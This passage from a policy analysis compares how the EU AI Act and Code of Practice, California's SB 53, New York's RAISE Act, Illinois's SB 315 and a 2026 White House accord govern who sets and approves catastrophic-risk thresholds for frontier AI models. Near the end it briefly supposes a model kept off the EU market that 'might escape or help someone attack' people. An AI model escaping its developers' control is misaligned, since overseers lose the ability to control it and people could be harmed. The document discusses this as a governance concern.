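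Signing the Code has limited legal effect. Following it helps a company show that it complies, but the Code states that this is not conclusive evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that only harmonised standards (official technical standards) create a legal presumption of compliance. It also reports, citing the proposal for the EU's Digital Omnibus, that the package removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU.

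Under the AI Act, the AI Office has been able since August 2, 2026 to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

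The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives August 29. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

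In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office could use the same power to ask who approved the old safeguards, when the directors learned that those safeguards had failed, and who agreed to resume training.

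### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk.

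The words "comply with" in SB 53 turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty, so a developer that ignores its published threshold can face a penalty even if the threshold was stricter than it had to be. But SB 53 does not set a minimum threshold, and the developer can change its own. It has to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so it could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and disclose and explain the change almost a month later.

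SB 53 does not require a large developer to name a responsible person or to get board approval, even for its catastrophic-risk thresholds. The developer's framework must describe "internal governance practices", but one executive could approve everything if the framework said so accurately. The law mentions directors mainly in its whistleblower protections. A large developer must give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns about catastrophic risk, and must share their reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter.

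The law does not require an outside audit, only that the developer describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. California has since passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, but that process does not require developers to hire them.

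A predecessor, SB 1047, would have gone much further. It passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Under that ban, a court could have overruled a company's judgment of acceptable risk, although it would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant.

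SB 53 penalties are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million per violation (ZwillGen (2025)). A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, and its maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion. The California penalty alone would hardly make a board delay a valuable model, though a finding that a developer had lied about safety could also drive away customers.

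### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, which has no such ban.

Large developers in New York will have to publish a framework that covers their thresholds, but the state will not set them. The law is not known to require board approval or a yearly outside audit. The June 2025 bill required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but it is unconfirmed whether the final text keeps that duty. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

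New York adds an office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department's staff are used to asking boards how they approved a risk limit and what happened after a breach. A technical agency might be better at judging a biology test, but the department has more experience with internal governance, which the state laws mostly don't regulate.

Illinois's SB 315 differs from the other two mainly in requiring safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out this requirement among recent state laws. It is unconfirmed when the audits must begin, how independent the auditors must be, and whether the law also requires a named responsible person or a board vote. The law's value will depend largely on these details. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve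 a release under a very loose threshold, as long as the right executive had signed off.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

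The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". They will monitor their models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will also check it. Finally, each company will designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems they find, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

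On board structure, this is clearer than any of the state laws. It is also firmer in one respect than the EU's Code, which lets a company use some other independent body. The auditors' direct access to directors is valuable. But the four layers do not state what level of risk counts as an "issue" that the committee must see fixed, and they do not expressly give the committee power to stop a release. The terms OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general in 2025 give its committee that power.

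The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. It leaves the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves. Those meetings carry legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits against the companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

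Some later announcements match parts of the Accord. Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee in October, and OpenAI announced embedded outside assessors in November, though both companies may have planned these steps anyway. Zuckerberg and Musk could still replace the members of any such committee. A company that falsely claimed to have carried out the Accord might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but one that openly abandoned it would probably face only embarrassment.

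Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Drafting | Approving | Applying to a model | Changing or waiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
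| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, 2025) | The company defines and justifies measurable tiers | Whoever the company's own procedures specify | The company proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable, and tells the AI Office how it decided | Same approval as before, with a copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | The company describes how it defines thresholds | No approver specified | The company must follow its framework | The company publishes material changes and reasons within 30 days |
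| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Close to California's rule | No board vote known | Close to California's rule | Close to California's rule |
| Illinois SB 315 (start of audits unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Safety audits | Unconfirmed |
| White House Accord (voluntary, September 2026) | No threshold required | No approver specified | Internal and outside checks, with reports to an independent board committee | Not covered |

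The requirements are weakest on who approves a threshold. None of these instruments is known to require approval by independent directors. American regulators have long expected such approval from a large bank's board or its risk committee. A developer could comply with the Code and SB 53 while its chief executive approved, applied and changed the threshold.

These rules are still unusually demanding by international standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that fewer than one in three of the risk-assessment provisions it examined applied before a model's release, and that nearly half of the provisions made a public authority, rather than a company, responsible for assessing risk.

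### Should these regulators fix the level?

The AI Office has the best claim to set a limit, because it already has to judge whether a company's acceptance criteria are appropriate. Without its own standard, it mostly has to compare a company's conduct with that company's reasoning. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations" and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Verification would be more useful with a common limit, because an inspector could then find that a company had described its risk accurately but accepted too much of it.

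OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reserve some freedom to take rivals' weaker safeguards into account. If the same legal limit applied to every model sold in the EU, including Meta's, a company could no longer defend a risky release there by pointing to a rival that had done the same.

SB 53 centres on disclosure, so a developer can publish a threshold that is far too loose, follow it exactly and still comply with the law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten governance principles, found only partial or vague alignment, and asks whether rules centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

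The case against fixing a level now is mostly practical. Companies could bias their estimates to fit a numerical limit, and the AI Office would have to defend its own assumptions in court with very little data. The Code's requirement to use "state-of-the-art" methods also becomes stricter as methods improve, whereas a numerical limit would have to be revised.

None of the current instruments is well suited to the job either. The EU's Code is voluntary, so a binding level would need a change to the AI Act or perhaps a harmonised standard. California's legislators would not even let the attorney general adjust which companies SB 53 covers. A limit in one place would also have gaps, because a company could keep a model off the EU market and still train it and use it internally in the United States, where it might escape or help someone attack Europeans.

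These are strong objections to a single numerical limit, but they don't apply to a rule about who must approve one. The EU could change the definition of "confirmed" so that a framework, or any change that loosens it, needs the votes of a majority of independent directors. California could require the same before a change takes effect. Neither rule would require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The rule would have less effect at founder-controlled Meta and xAI, but even there it would identify the directors responsible for the decision and give a regulator someone to question.

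The AI Office may end up setting a level of acceptable risk anyway, because each time it accepts one company's criteria and rejects another's, it reveals something about how much risk it will tolerate, and companies will adjust. If it keeps those decisions confidential, only the companies and their lawyers will know where the limit is. Publishing its reasons, with the dangerous technical details removed, would let directors at other developers compare their thresholds with those it had rejected.
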